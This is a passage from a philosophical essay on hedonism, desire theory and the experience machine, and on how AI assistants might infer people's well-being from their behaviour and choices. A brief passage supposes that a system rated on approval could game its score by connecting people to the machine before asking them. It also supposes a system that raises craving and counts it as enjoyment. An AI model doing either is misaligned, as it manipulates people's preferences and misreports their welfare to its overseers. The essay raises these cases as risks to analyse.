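Researchers dispute how much B-19 enjoyed the current. Moan and Heath (1972) write in *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male* that he reported pleasure and euphoria and that they observed both. Berridge and Kringelbach found no quotation in Heath's account in which B-19 calls the stimulation pleasant, and no description of him looking or sounding pleased. They add that it never replaced sex for him and only made him want sex more. The missing quotation is weak evidence that he felt no pleasure, since psychiatrists often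 paraphrase their patients. But Heath was hoping to find pleasure, and the neuropsychologist Elliot Valenstein accused him of reading what he wanted into his data. Heath's count of the presses is less open to interpretation than his account of B-19's feelings.

*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her right thalamus, in a nucleus that relays sensations from the body. The current gave her erotic sensations, and she came to use it compulsively. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes the paper's description of her. At the worst times she stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. She developed a chronic ulcer on the tip of the finger she used to turn the dial, and she often tampered with the device to get a stronger current. Sometimes she begged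 for help in limiting her access to it, then soon demanded it back. Over two years she also developed attacks of anxiety and became almost completely inactive. Portenoy and colleagues concluded that people can become addicted to deep brain stimulation. Applying the interest requirement to her means deciding whether her pleas for limits or her demands for the device better express what she cares about.

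Another patient, a man with narcolepsy, carried a small stimulator that counted his button presses for seventeen weeks. HedWeb's text of *Toward a Psychocivilized Society*, by the brain-implant researcher José Delgado, describes the patient's favourite button, which stimulated the septal area. It made him feel "good", as if he were building up to an orgasm, but he could never reach one and was often impatient and anxious. The button also greatly relieved his narcolepsy, so he had a reason to press it whether or not he enjoyed it.

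Heath had noticed something similar. His 1963 paper on two patients, *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, reports that people will stimulate some regions at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. One possible reason is relief. According to *The Medial Septum as a Potential Target for Treating Brain Disorders*, septal stimulation partly relieved pain in 12 of 19 patients in one group, but only one of six in another group got satisfactory relief. A hedonist counts relief from pain as a gain, so these patients may have been better off even if the current gave them no pleasure.

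### Electrodes under a doctor's control

Surgeons now implant electrodes to treat Parkinson's disease, chronic pain and some psychiatric disorders. Berridge and Kringelbach describe a 2008 study in which Thomas Schlaepfer and colleagues stimulated the nucleus accumbens, a structure central to motivation, in depressed patients. The patients usually could not tell whether the current was on. One man noticed no change but remarked that he was in Cologne and had never visited the cathedral. He went the day after his operation. A woman said she would like to take up bowling again after twelve years. The researchers reported seeing no sign of pleasure during stimulation.

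Other doctors have found that stimulating the same structure can produce euphoria. Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* discusses a 2012 paper on this, *How Happy Is Too Happy?*, which warns that changing the settings can turn a healthy good mood into mania. The paper finds no convincing objection in principle to making healthy people happier this way, but says that for now the risk of severe harm, the cost and the lack of evidence of benefit count against it.

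Nautilus asks whether the doctors or the patient should set the level of stimulation. A hedonist can leave it to the patient only if patients choose the level they enjoy most, and the case of the woman with the thalamic electrode gives reason to doubt that they do.

Her case shows that a person can go on stimulating herself while the rest of her life falls apart. One case can't show how often this happens, especially as doctors are more likely to write up a startling patient than an uneventful one. We can also learn little about healthy people from these cases, because all the patients were ill before their operations, their electrodes were in different places, and some may have been pressing for relief. Researchers had to go back to animals to find out what the pressing means.

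### Wanting and liking

Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, distinguishes wanting, the pull towards a thing, from liking, the pleasure in it. The two normally go together, so we can't tell from an animal's efforts to get food which of them is driving it. Berridge used facial expressions as a sign of liking that did not depend on effort. Newborn babies lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, and so do apes and rats.

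In the 1980s most researchers believed that the brain chemical dopamine produced pleasure. Robinson and Berridge recall in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2024) that they believed it too, and expected rats without dopamine to stop enjoying sugar. Berridge and his colleagues destroyed 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the relevant parts of rats' brains. The rats never again ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord. But when the experimenters put a sweet solution into the rats' mouths, the rats licked their lips as much as normal rats did. They also gaped at the taste once they had learned to dislike it, so the licking was not just a fixed reflex to sugar.

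Berridge and Valenstein ran the opposite test in 1991. They stimulated the lateral hypothalamus, a site where rats will work to receive current, and the rats ate at least four times as much as usual. If the current had made food more enjoyable, the rats should have licked their lips more. They did not, and if anything they reacted to pure sugar as though it were slightly bitter. Berridge and Kringelbach grant that the current might still have caused some pleasure separate from the food.

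Drug injections separate wanting from liking more finely. The rat's nucleus accumbens has a "hotspot" of about a cubic millimetre near its front, where an opioid drug at least doubles the liking reactions to sugar. Dopamine stimulation in the same spot makes the rat want to eat more but leaves its liking unchanged. Further back, the opioid halves the liking reactions but increases the desire to eat as much as it does in the hotspot. Someone who recorded only how eagerly the rats ate could not tell which were enjoying their food more and which less.

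Human studies mostly support the same conclusion. The Parkinson's patients who still enjoy chocolate milk resemble the rats without dopamine. Surges of dopamine do not raise people's ratings of pleasure, and some patients on high doses of drugs that mimic it gamble or shop compulsively without reporting intense pleasure. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a dose of cocaine too low to feel or another for salt water. They said both buttons were worthless and often insisted they had tried the two equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more.

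Robinson and Berridge are defending their own theory, and they acknowledge that prominent addiction researchers still write as if less dopamine meant less pleasure. They say most neuroscientists who study emotion have given up that view. *The Endogenous Opioid System in Compulsive Eating*, a 2026 review, routinely uses the distinction between wanting and liking. Many researchers disagree with Berridge and think dopamine's main job is to help animals learn about rewards, not to make them want things. But they don't treat dopamine as a source of pleasure either.

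Cocaine is a harder case for the theory, because it raises dopamine and people enjoy it. Berridge and Kringelbach suggest that it also releases the brain's own opioids, or that users partly mistake intense wanting for pleasure. Both explanations are plausible, but the second makes the theory difficult to test, because the same explanation can be used to dismiss almost any report of pleasure that contradicts the theory.

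Berridge and Kringelbach put "liking" in quotation marks when they mean a bodily reaction, such as a rat's facial expression, which they say can occur without any conscious pleasure. Hedonists, however, care about conscious pleasure. The experiments are strong evidence that a brain can produce motivation without the usual signs of enjoyment, but weaker evidence about what any animal felt. Berridge and Kringelbach conclude that most of the published cases of electrodes in humans do not look very pleasant, but they leave open whether some electrodes cause real pleasure.

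### What a count of presses measures

Suppose the developers of a hedonist system have no scanner, so they estimate pleasure from behaviour. They assume that when a person leaves one activity for another, she finds the second more pleasant. The schoolteacher agrees to try an electrode like the thalamic patient's, and soon she leaves her Friday dinners, which she enjoys at 6 out of 10, to use it. The system infers that the electrode gives her a pleasure of at least 7. Sixteen hours at 7 come to 112, compared with 46 for one of her good days, so the system gives her as much access as she will take.

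But perhaps the current has a very strong pull and a pleasantness of only 1. Then her day on the electrode contains 16 units of pleasure, about a third of what she had before. The system reports that it has more than doubled her well-being, although by the hedonist's own formula it has made her much worse off. People can recognize this mistake without valuing friendship or contact with reality.

Goodhart's law applies here too, and there is some reason to expect that a search for whatever people pursue hardest will end with things they want without liking. Berridge argues in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* that the brain's circuitry for liking is small and fragile, while its circuitry for wanting is large and robust. If so, it will usually be easier to increase a person's desire for something than her enjoyment of it, and a system that measures success by her behaviour will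 count either as success. This can happen without an electrode, since a feed or a chatbot can also keep people using it after they have stopped enjoying it.

Attitudinal hedonists define pleasure as experience that a person wants. If craving counts as wanting, they might have to accept that the schoolteacher's sixteen hours on the electrode were intensely pleasurable after all. Heathwood could answer that the schoolteacher craved the next press rather than the present feeling, but an AI system would then have to distinguish the two, and it couldn't do that by counting presses.

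Asking the thalamic patient how she was doing would help. Her pleas for someone to limit her access to the stimulator were better evidence of this than her use of the dial. But a person who mistakes craving for enjoyment will give the wrong answer.

Brain imaging is the nearest thing to the imagined scanner. Activity in one part of the orbitofrontal cortex, behind the forehead, tracks how pleasant people find a food and falls as they eat their fill of it. Berridge and Kringelbach caution that this activity may result from pleasure rather than cause it. They also describe a patient who had lost the orbitofrontal cortex and much else, but who still spoke of "a strong feeling of happiness" at being with the experimenters. A system that measured pleasure only from activity in that region would have detected none in this patient.

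None of this rules out a true pleasure machine. Its designers would have to target liking, perhaps through human counterparts of the rat's hotspots. Berridge and Kringelbach guess that these might be about a cubic centimetre each. The designers would need to deliver the right chemical to the right place, and probably to more than one place at once, because blocking opioids in either of two linked hotspots in a rat stops the other from increasing liking. The rat injections also only strengthened a response to sugar already in the animal's mouth.

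## What people choose when offered the experience machine

Nozick expected most people to refuse to enter his hypothetical experience machine, and for decades many philosophers treated such a refusal as a decisive objection to hedonism. Since 2010 researchers have asked students, philosophers and paid volunteers whether they would enter, using different versions of the question. The share who chose the machine ranged from a tenth to almost nine-tenths, depending on the version.

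### Asking people outside the machine

Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave Nozick's original case to 79 first-year students of philosophy and marketing. Sixty-six, or 84 per cent, chose reality, but many of their reasons had little to do with reality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, about a third of those who refused ignored something that the case stipulates, for example by worrying that the machine would malfunction. Some said they had responsibilities to others, although Nozick lets everyone else plug in too. In this version the user comes out every two years, and 9 per cent of those who refused said that coming out would be depressing, a reason a hedonist could give. Another tenth found the machine scary or unnatural. Weijers attributed this to overactive imaginations, but the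 machine's artificiality was one of Nozick's own reasons for staying out, as the encyclopedia article notes.

Philosophers refuse about as often as students. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* show that in a 2020 survey of philosophers who publish in English, 77 per cent of the 1,642 who answered would not enter the machine or leaned that way, while 13 per cent would enter. The survey also found that 53 per cent of 967 respondents favoured objective list theory, 19 per cent desire theory, and 13 per cent hedonism or the broader view that only experiences matter. A quarter gave some other answer, and respondents could pick more than one. About the same share would enter the machine as favour hedonism, but the totals do not show whether they are the same people.

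In *Editors' thoughts*, the survey's editors, Bourget and Chalmers, say they left the details of the machine to the reader and perhaps should have asked whether it is rational to enter. Philosophical training does not seem to make the answers much more reliable. In *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, Löhr (2018) found that philosophers are not immune to the biases of lay people. Of those who chose reality, 46 per cent of the philosophers and 39 per cent of the lay people had rejected part of the case or added something to it. For example, one philosopher answered, "I cannot ignore my husband and son."

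### Asking people who are already inside

Status quo bias is an irrational preference for things to stay as they are. It may lead people to vote for whoever is already in office or to keep a car they ought to trade in. In Nozick's case, the life outside the machine is both real and the life people already have, so a refusal could come from valuing reality or from preferring the status quo. In 1994 the legal scholar Adam Kolber suggested separating these motives by reversing the case. If people already in the machine care about reality, they should ask to leave.

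In 2010, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked American undergraduates who had not studied philosophy whether they would leave an experience machine if they were already in one. In his story, as The Chronicle of Higher Education describes it, a man comes to your door and apologises for a mistake. He tells you that your brain is connected to an experience machine and that your whole life so far has been a computer program, then asks whether you would like to leave. De Brigard told one group nothing about their real lives, and 54 per cent chose to leave. He told a second group that they were really in a maximum security prison, and 13 per cent chose to leave. He told a third group that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, and 50 per cent chose to leave.

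De Brigard concluded that people are attached to the life they have been living, whether or not it is virtual. But each group had only 24 people, as Weijers (2018) notes in *Experience Machine Experiments*. The difference between 54 and 50 per cent is one student, and either figure could easily be 20 points higher or lower in a larger population. De Brigard also did not give his students Nozick's original case, so nobody knows how many of them would have refused to enter. The encyclopedia quotes only his 13 per cent figure, which mostly shows that people prefer a pleasant illusion to prison.

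Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, points out that reversing the case does not remove status quo bias, because the bias now favours the machine. People who leave the machine also lose everyone they know, and Weijers reports Basil Smith's argument that wanting to keep one's relationships may be perfectly rational. When De Brigard added that life outside was "not at all like the life you have experienced so far", 59 per cent chose to stay. When Smith put more emphasis on having to start again and asked a broader sample in two countries, 71 per cent did. But the friends inside the machine may be only part of the program, in which case someone who stays for their sake is not choosing contact with reality, even if she is not biased.

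De Brigard still defends his conclusion in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025). He adds risk aversion to the reasons people refuse the machine, and cites users of virtual worlds such as Second Life who find their experiences there meaningful. These users are weak evidence about the machine, since they can log off and the people they meet are real.

### Choosing for a stranger

Weijers tried to make the starting point neutral. He asked 77 students to choose for a stranger, Boris, who has just learned that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. Boris must now choose the machine or reality for the rest of his life, and he will not remember choosing. The students had to ignore the effects on other people, assume that the machine works perfectly, and say what would be best for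 Boris. About 55 per cent chose the machine, compared with 16 per cent in Nozick's case.

Not all of this change is due to status quo bias. Weijers also tested intermediate versions, and in his 2018 slides he divides the change into three steps. Removing distracting features while people still chose for themselves raised the share choosing the machine by 16 percentage points, having them choose for a stranger raised it by another 12, and dividing the stranger's past equally between the machine and reality raised it by 12 more. Only the last step isolates the effect of the starting point. In a 2011 run, 60 per cent of 124 students chose the machine for a stranger with a divided past, and 48 per cent of 93 chose it for a stranger without one. That difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, even on a lenient test. The starting point probably affects people's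 answers, but by less than De Brigard's reversal suggests, at least when they choose for someone else.

Other changes to the scenario affect people's choices as much or more. Hindriks and Douven (2018) found that 29 per cent of their participants would enter the machine, while 53 per cent would take a pill that made their experiences more pleasant. Someone who takes the pill still sees the world as it is and keeps her friends, so this comparison doesn't isolate status quo bias either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that the choice about the pill is between pleasure and having feelings that suit the situation. The result suggests that many people who refuse the machine don't mind artificial pleasure as such.

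Weijers later tested the effect of relationships on volunteers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. He asked 140 of them what would be best for themselves, and 42 per cent said they should accept a permanent place in a machine. He then told a second group of 101 that all their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own and would be out of reach whatever they decided. In this group 68 per cent said they should accept, though nearly a third still preferred the real world without their family and friends. The higher rate of acceptance fits Smith's argument that many people refuse to switch because they want to keep their existing relationships.

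### From refusing the machine to rejecting hedonism

Even if everyone valued reality for its own sake, that would not show that reality is good for them, just as most people valuing wealth does not show that wealth is good in itself. The encyclopedia therefore argues more modestly that reality matters in itself to a great many people, and that the best explanation is that it is good in itself. The experiments weaken this argument because they support some of the other explanations hedonists give for why people refuse the machine.

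These findings give hedonists little positive support, though. About 45 per cent of Weijers's students chose reality for Boris, even though it offered him far less pleasure, he was equally used to both lives, and the students had been told to ignore everybody else. Weijers concludes that his case provides no strong evidence for or against hedonism.

Rowland adds that those who chose the machine for Boris need not be hedonists either. They may think that contact with reality is good for him but that so much extra pleasure is better. To test this, Rowland rewrote the case so that Boris would be equally happy in either life. Of 81 people given this version on Mechanical Turk, 73 chose reality.

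A hedonist should say that it makes no difference which life this Boris chooses, but Rowland did not offer participants that answer. According to the encyclopedia, this omission severely undermines the study. Rowland reasonably replies that people who saw no difference should have split about evenly between the two boxes, and that only one of the 73 who chose reality said in their explanation that it made no difference.

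Buscicchi (2021), in *The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure*, makes a better objection, which he calls the freebie problem. When both lives are equally pleasant, Boris loses no pleasure by living in reality, so even someone who is 95 per cent sure that hedonism is true should choose reality for him, in case hedonism is false. Rowland's result therefore shows that most people think reality *might* be worth something, but not how much pleasure they would give up for it.

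The simplest reading of these results is that most people give reality some weight, but many would trade it for enough pleasure. *Experience machines, conflicting intuitions and the bipartite characterization of well-being* (2018) treats people's answers as calculations about what they would gain and lose, not as direct intuitions about what is good for them. If this is right, a system would learn more by asking a person how much happier the machine would have to make her before she accepted it, which none of these experiments measured.

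### From refusing the machine to her own good

A person may also refuse the machine for reasons unrelated to her own good, like the mother who stays out for her children's sake. De Brigard and PhilPapers asked people only what they would do, while Weijers and Rowland asked what would be best for Boris himself. Löhr mentions that some people who reject the machine for themselves would advise a stranger to enter it. They may be biased about their own lives, but they also know what they care about, while all they know about the stranger may be that he was happier in the machine.

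On a desire theory, a person's refusal counts directly against the machine if she understands the offer and wants a real life for herself, because the machine would frustrate that important desire. The same theory implies that the machine could be good for the minority who want to enter it, which many of the machine's critics would find hard to accept.

The interest requirement is harder to apply, because the machine's pleasures come with losses. Just as a woman who turns down a well-paid job abroad can still care about money, the retired schoolteacher may refuse the machine and still find its pleasures attractive. If she is thinking clearly, her refusal shows that she cares more about what she would lose. A system cannot infer from it that the pleasures would be worth nothing to her.

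### Asking before and asking after

A system could decide whether the schoolteacher should live in the machine by asking her. If it asks her in her garden, she will probably refuse, as 84 per cent of Weijers's students did. If it connects her anyway, tells her a year later where she is and asks whether she wants to leave, she may well choose to stay, as 46 per cent of De Brigard's students did when they knew nothing about life outside.

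If both percentages held for the same hundred people, 84 would refuse to enter and 46 would refuse to leave, so at least 30 would do both. The real figures come from different students answering hypothetical questions, so this is only an illustration. But a system that always followed the latest answer would get opposite instructions from those people, who might be sincere both times.

The right response depends on why the answers differ. If status quo bias explains the difference, at least one of the two answers is a mistake, and the system should look for a neutral way of asking, as Weijers did with Boris. If Smith is right, both answers may be sound, because the schoolteacher has different things to lose each time. By entering, she would lose her garden and her Friday dinners, and by leaving a year later, she would lose the companions and projects she has in the machine. Someone then has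 to decide whether attachments that the system itself produced should count.

A system rated on people's approval could score well by connecting people to the machine first and asking them afterwards. Developers can prevent this by requiring the system to ask before it changes anything important. That rule favours the person's current situation, which is sensible when a change would be hard to undo, but it may keep an unhappy person in that situation.

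The schoolteacher's mood may also affect her answer. In Weijers's survey of 140 volunteers, those who had felt more depressed during the past week were more likely to accept the machine. He tested many possible predictors without correcting for their number, so this result could be due to chance. If the effect is real, her answer could depend on which week the system asks her.

If someone refuses the machine, it would help for the system to ask her why. If she is afraid that the machine will break down, the system can give her better information. If her sister needs her, she has a good reason to refuse, but that reason does not show that the machine would be bad for her. If she wants to grow real roses, her answer does bear on her own good. Weijers cautions that the reasons people give may not be what moved them, so the system should also vary the offer. If she still refuses a machine she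 believes is perfectly reliable, fear of a breakdown was not her only reason.

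## An assistant that gives a person whatever she wants

On a desire theory, an assistant only has to find out what a person wants and how strongly, and then bring it about. If she refuses the experience machine, it does not have to ask why. This can lead to odd results, as the cases of two imaginary men show, even though it sounds like a modest and respectful way to help someone.

### The grass counter and the radio man

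In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls imagined a talented man whose aim in life is to count the blades of grass in park squares and on well-trimmed lawns. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined being in a "strange functional state" that disposed him to turn on any radio he saw was off.

An assistant that satisfies desires could serve both men efficiently. It could map the local lawns for the first man, keep his tally and drive him to a new park whenever he finished one. It could fill the second man's house with radios that switch off after a minute, so that he could satisfy his desire hundreds of times a day. If well-being were just the number of satisfied desires, the second man would soon have a very good life.

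Quinn was attacking the view that reasons for action come from desires. He could not see how the radio man's odd state gave the man any reason to turn on radios, even when he would lose nothing by it. *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (Heathwood, 2019) applies the example to a person's good. If doing something benefits a man, he has some reason to do it, so if the radio man has no reason to turn on radios, doing so does not benefit him.

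People disagree more about the grass counter. *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, by Heathwood, describes two replies that a desire theorist can make. The first is that the man would lose interest in grass if he fully and vividly understood what else he could do with his life. An assistant could test this by introducing him to chess, company and mathematics. But he might try them all and go back to the lawn, since knowing what chess is like does not guarantee liking it. Heathwood mentions a suspicion that people who expect information to remove such desires are assuming that some things are not good to get, which a desire theorist cannot assume.

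The second reply is to accept that counting is good for him, as Rawls did. We can still find the life ugly or wasteful without thinking that he is badly off. This is fairly easy to accept if we picture him absorbed and happy on the grass, but much harder if we picture him trudging from lawn to lawn without pleasure, even though his aim is the same in both cases.

### Assistance games

So far the assistant has known what each man wants, but a real assistant would have to find out. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) restates three principles that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has proposed for such a machine. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are. Its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

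Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, with Russell as a co-author, gave this idea a mathematical form that researchers now call an assistance game. A person and a robot both observe the state of the world, s, and each chooses an action. Both then receive the same reward,

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

where a_H is the person's action, a_R is the robot's, and θ stands for what the person wants. She knows θ. The robot has only a probability for each value θ might take, and it revises these probabilities as it watches her. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning has an odd flaw that this arrangement avoids. A robot that simply adopted the goals it inferred would see a woman making coffee every morning and start wanting coffee itself. In an assistance game it learns to get coffee for her.

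The robot's uncertainty gives it a reason to consult her. Suppose it is deciding whether to cancel the retired schoolteacher's Friday dinner. It thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that cancelling would leave her 10 units better off, because she is tired, and a 40 per cent chance that it would leave her 10 units worse off. If it cancels without asking, the expected gain is 2. If it asks first and she says no whenever cancelling would be bad for her, the expected gain is 6. The benefit of asking depends on her knowing what is good for her and answering accordingly.

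The person also has a reason to teach the assistant what she wants, even if that means acting differently than she would alone. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, she can make two items of office supplies, and a robot can then make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and a staple 0.48. If she were working alone, she would make two paperclips. But a robot that saw this might conclude that she cares mainly about paperclips and make 90 more, for a total value of 47.8. If she instead makes one of each, and the robot correctly infers that she is nearly indifferent, it makes 50 of each, for a total of 51.

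Later work has made these games more realistic. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) finds exact solutions for problems in which a single step can resolve the robot's uncertainty. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies people and assistants who interact repeatedly. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier experiments had about ten possible goals or fewer, such as collecting lemons or gemstones, whereas its own assistant faces about 10^400 possible goals. All of this research measures success by θ, so if θ gives weight only to counted grass, the ideal assistant drives the person around and keeps a tally.

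### What a choice reveals

To infer θ, a robot needs some rule that connects what people want to what they do. It cannot assume that they always choose the best option, because people make mistakes and vary from day to day. The usual rule, as Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe it, makes the probability of a choice grow with the exponential of its expected value:

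P(c) ∝ exp(β U(c))

Here U(c) is the expected value of choice c, and β measures how reliably the person chooses the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to choosing the best option every time. For two options A and B, the rule implies

U(A) − U(B) = (1/β) ln [P(A) / P(B)]

Suppose that on 100 free mornings the schoolteacher goes into the garden 90 times and works on her book 10 times. If β is 1, she values the garden more than the book by ln 9, or about 2.2. But we can't infer β from her choices alone. If β is 2, the same choices imply a difference of 1.1, and if it is ½, a difference of 4.4. They also fit a β of −1 if she values the book more by 2.2, which would mean that she tends to choose what she wants less. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that favouring simpler explanations does not reliably exclude this. Researchers rule it out by assuming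 that people are roughly rational, which is sensible enough in her case.

If the radio man turns on 90 of the 100 silent radios he passes, the formula again gives 2.2, now in favour of turning them on. If he turns on 99, it gives 4.6. The figure grows without limit as he becomes more reliable, so if his compulsion were perfect, turning on radios would look like the greatest good in his life. The formula correctly measures how strongly he is disposed to turn on radios, but being disposed to choose something need not make it good for him. Asking him first would not help if he said yes to every radio. The same problem arises when a company infers what is good for people from their clicks.

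### Behavioural desire and genuine attraction

Heathwood is a desire theorist, but he thinks the radio man's desire is the wrong kind. He starts from Justin Gosling's example of a man who longs to go for a country walk but spends the afternoon visiting a depressed acquaintance to comfort him. The man would naturally say that he did not want to make the visit at all. Yet he chose freely, so in some sense he must have wanted to make it more than he wanted to walk. Heathwood concludes that "want" has two senses.

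A person wants something in the behavioural sense if she is disposed to try to get it, and the strength of that desire depends on which things she would choose over others. She wants it in the other sense, which Heathwood calls genuine attraction, if she finds it appealing and is at least somewhat enthusiastic about it. The strength of this desire is how much the thing appeals to her. Heathwood holds that only genuine attraction matters to well-being, and supports this with cases in which the two kinds of desire diverge.

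| Case | What the person would choose | What appeals to the person | Heathwood's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| You let a friend have the last slice of pizza, though you crave it | The friend eats it | Eating it yourself | You acted against your own interest |
| The radio man | Turning on the radio | Nothing | No benefit |
| A smoker resists constant cravings for a month | Not smoking | Smoking | A bad month, though it may pay off later |
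| A museum visitor thinks how horrible it would be to be eaten by a dinosaur | Not being eaten, above almost anything else | Nothing much, since she feels no danger | No benefit from having this desire satisfied |

The pizza case also shows how an assistant could go wrong with a kind person. If she gives away the last slice nine times out of ten, the formula implies that she values going without it. An assistant that relied on the formula would arrange more sacrifices and count each one as a gain for her. But Heathwood does not exclude all unselfish desires. If she delights in seeing her friend enjoy the pizza, giving it away may be best for her too.

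Heathwood himself compares the distinction to Berridge's contrast between wanting and liking. It also fits Railton's version of the interest requirement, because a person can be disposed to reach for a switch without finding anything attractive. Heathwood's theory implies that an assistant should drive the grass counter to the park if counting delights him, but should not buy the radio man any more radios.

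Economists have tended to prefer the behavioural sense because they can measure it from choices. Heathwood replies that being easy to measure does not make a theory of well-being true. He is right, but his theory makes an assistant's job harder, because it would have to learn what people choose and also whether they look forward to those things and enjoy them when they come.

Heathwood's theory also implies that nothing can benefit a being to whom nothing appeals. He imagines a being that plays chess to win but does not mind losing. He suspects that if we think winning is good for it, we are picturing someone like Spock from *Star Trek*, who does have feelings. This is persuasive about a being that never minds anything, but less so about a woman in a long depression who still goes to her Friday dinners because she believes in keeping up with friends. Heathwood would have to say that the dinners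 do her no good in themselves until they appeal to her again.

### What she would want if she knew more

Genuine attraction can also rest on ignorance. Heathwood imagines longing for a slice of cherry pie without knowing that he has become severely allergic to cherries. An assistant that knew about the allergy should warn him. Many desire theorists explain why by idealising, or counting what a person *would* want if she were fully informed about everything except what is good.

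James Griffin objects that a better-informed version of himself might love caviar, but that giving him caviar now would not benefit him, because he has not learned to enjoy it. Desire theorists such as Railton answer by treating the informed self as an adviser. A person's good then depends on what this adviser would want for him as he actually is, and a sensible adviser would not choose caviar for someone who dislikes it.

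But an adviser who knows everything might despise the person she advises. Heathwood imagines her thinking that if she were ever as ignorant and uncultivated as he is, she would rather be shot. The obvious fix is to require the adviser to be benevolent, so that she wants what is good for him. Under the theory, his good is then whatever an informed person who wanted his good would want for him. This circularity is the main difficulty in writing informed desires into a specification, because a system would have to know what is good for him to model the adviser.

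In the pie example, an assistant can avoid the difficulty by mentioning the allergy and letting him decide. That does not help with choices between whole ways of life, because nobody could take in all the facts.

Heathwood prefers to count people's actual desires and add them up over time. Eating the pie is good in itself for the man who craves it, but it frustrates many of his later desires, such as not to feel sick and to go hiking. Eating it is therefore bad for him overall, and Heathwood can explain why without an imaginary adviser. An assistant that uses this method has to count desires that the person does not have yet.

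### Satisfied desires that leave a person cold

Suppose that at sixteen the schoolteacher wanted to leave school and race motorcycles. An assistant could predict very accurately that if she trained as a teacher instead, she would eventually have a job, a garden and a circle of friends that she would by then want very much, and that the total of her satisfied desires would be much higher. When the assistant describes this life and tells her it is the best one for her, she feels nothing.

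Critics have used cases like this to turn the interest requirement, one of the main arguments for desire theory, against the theory itself. They distinguish two readings of the requirement. On the broad reading, a good must appeal to a person both when she receives it and when she is deciding whether to pursue it. Desire theory fails this test because it recommends a life that doesn't appeal to the sixteen-year-old. On the narrow reading, a good has to appeal to her only when she receives it. Desire theory passes, since she will want the garden when she has it, but this reading allows someone to be unmoved by her own good for decades. It also gives no reason to prefer desire theory to hedonism if every pleasure appeals to us as a feeling while it lasts.

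A desire theorist may answer that the girl must find *something* attractive in the teacher's life, such as a comfortable house. Perhaps she does, but that does not explain why the teacher's life is better for her when the life with motorcycles attracts her far more. The theorist could also appeal to what she would want if she vividly understood her future, but that would bring back the problems with idealising.

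This argument seems to succeed against using the requirement to support desire theory. It is weaker against the theory itself, because a life can quite plausibly be good for someone at forty even if it bored them at sixteen. The broad reading would stop an assistant from counting the garden as part of her good, while the narrow reading would let it steer her towards a life she finds dreary. That would be even more worrying if the assistant could influence what she came to want.

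If desire is only a disposition to act, the theory fails even the narrow reading, because the radio man is unmoved while satisfying his desires. A desire can also be satisfied without the person ever finding out. Derek Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who seems to have a fatal illness and strongly wanting him to recover. Years later the stranger recovers, but Parfit never hears of it. It is hard to believe that this made Parfit's life go better. Heathwood suggests counting only satisfactions that the person is aware of, but then a man whose wife has an affair loses nothing if he never learns of it, and the schoolteacher loses nothing if she never learns that her book rests on a forged deed.

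### Preferences as the target and preferences as evidence

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems with a broad role in someone's life should not aim at satisfying her preferences at all, mainly because people form preferences from reasons and from values such as honesty, beauty and health. A ranking of two options leaves those reasons out. A system that has recorded only that the schoolteacher prefers the garden to the book cannot predict what she would want if she moved to a flat.

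Preferences can also have gaps. Someone might have to choose between staying in a democracy where she risks severe poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may neither prefer one option nor regard them as equally good. A formula that gives each option a single number has to rank one higher or score them equally, so it would represent her as having a preference or an indifference she doesn't have.

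Preferences also change. When a person's preferences change because she learns something, a system can aim at what she would want with more information. But her tastes may also drift, or she may deliberately take up a new way of life or adapt to oppressive conditions, and her new preferences may then be no better informed than her old ones. In those cases, something other than her preferences has to determine which ones the system should serve.

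Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a general-purpose system should instead aim to be a good assistant. Such an assistant is aware of its uncertainty, helps people think through hard choices without pretending to know the answer, lets their values develop without manipulating them, and respects other people. They add that common training methods already work somewhat like this, because the people who compare a model's answers usually judge which one is more helpful or truthful, not which one they would personally like to receive.

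This is a strong case against treating a table of choices as a complete account of what someone cares about, but a weaker one against desire theory. A desire theorist can agree that desires have gaps, change over time and rest on reasons, and still hold that satisfying them is what makes a life go well. The proposal also leaves open what a person's interests are. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues worry that some social norms shape preferences "contrary to an individual's best interests", but an assistant could recognise such a case only if it had some idea of those interests.

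A person's choices are still among the best evidence an assistant can get about her good, whichever theory is true. If hedonism is true, the assistant needs to know what she enjoys, and people usually choose things they expect to enjoy. If the interest requirement is true, it must know what appeals to her, and she is usually the best judge of that. Even if an objective list theory is true, it has to find out which friendships and achievements are possible for her. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues likewise describe the preferences that researchers collect as information about what people care about, and they expect a good assistant to keep learning what each user prefers.

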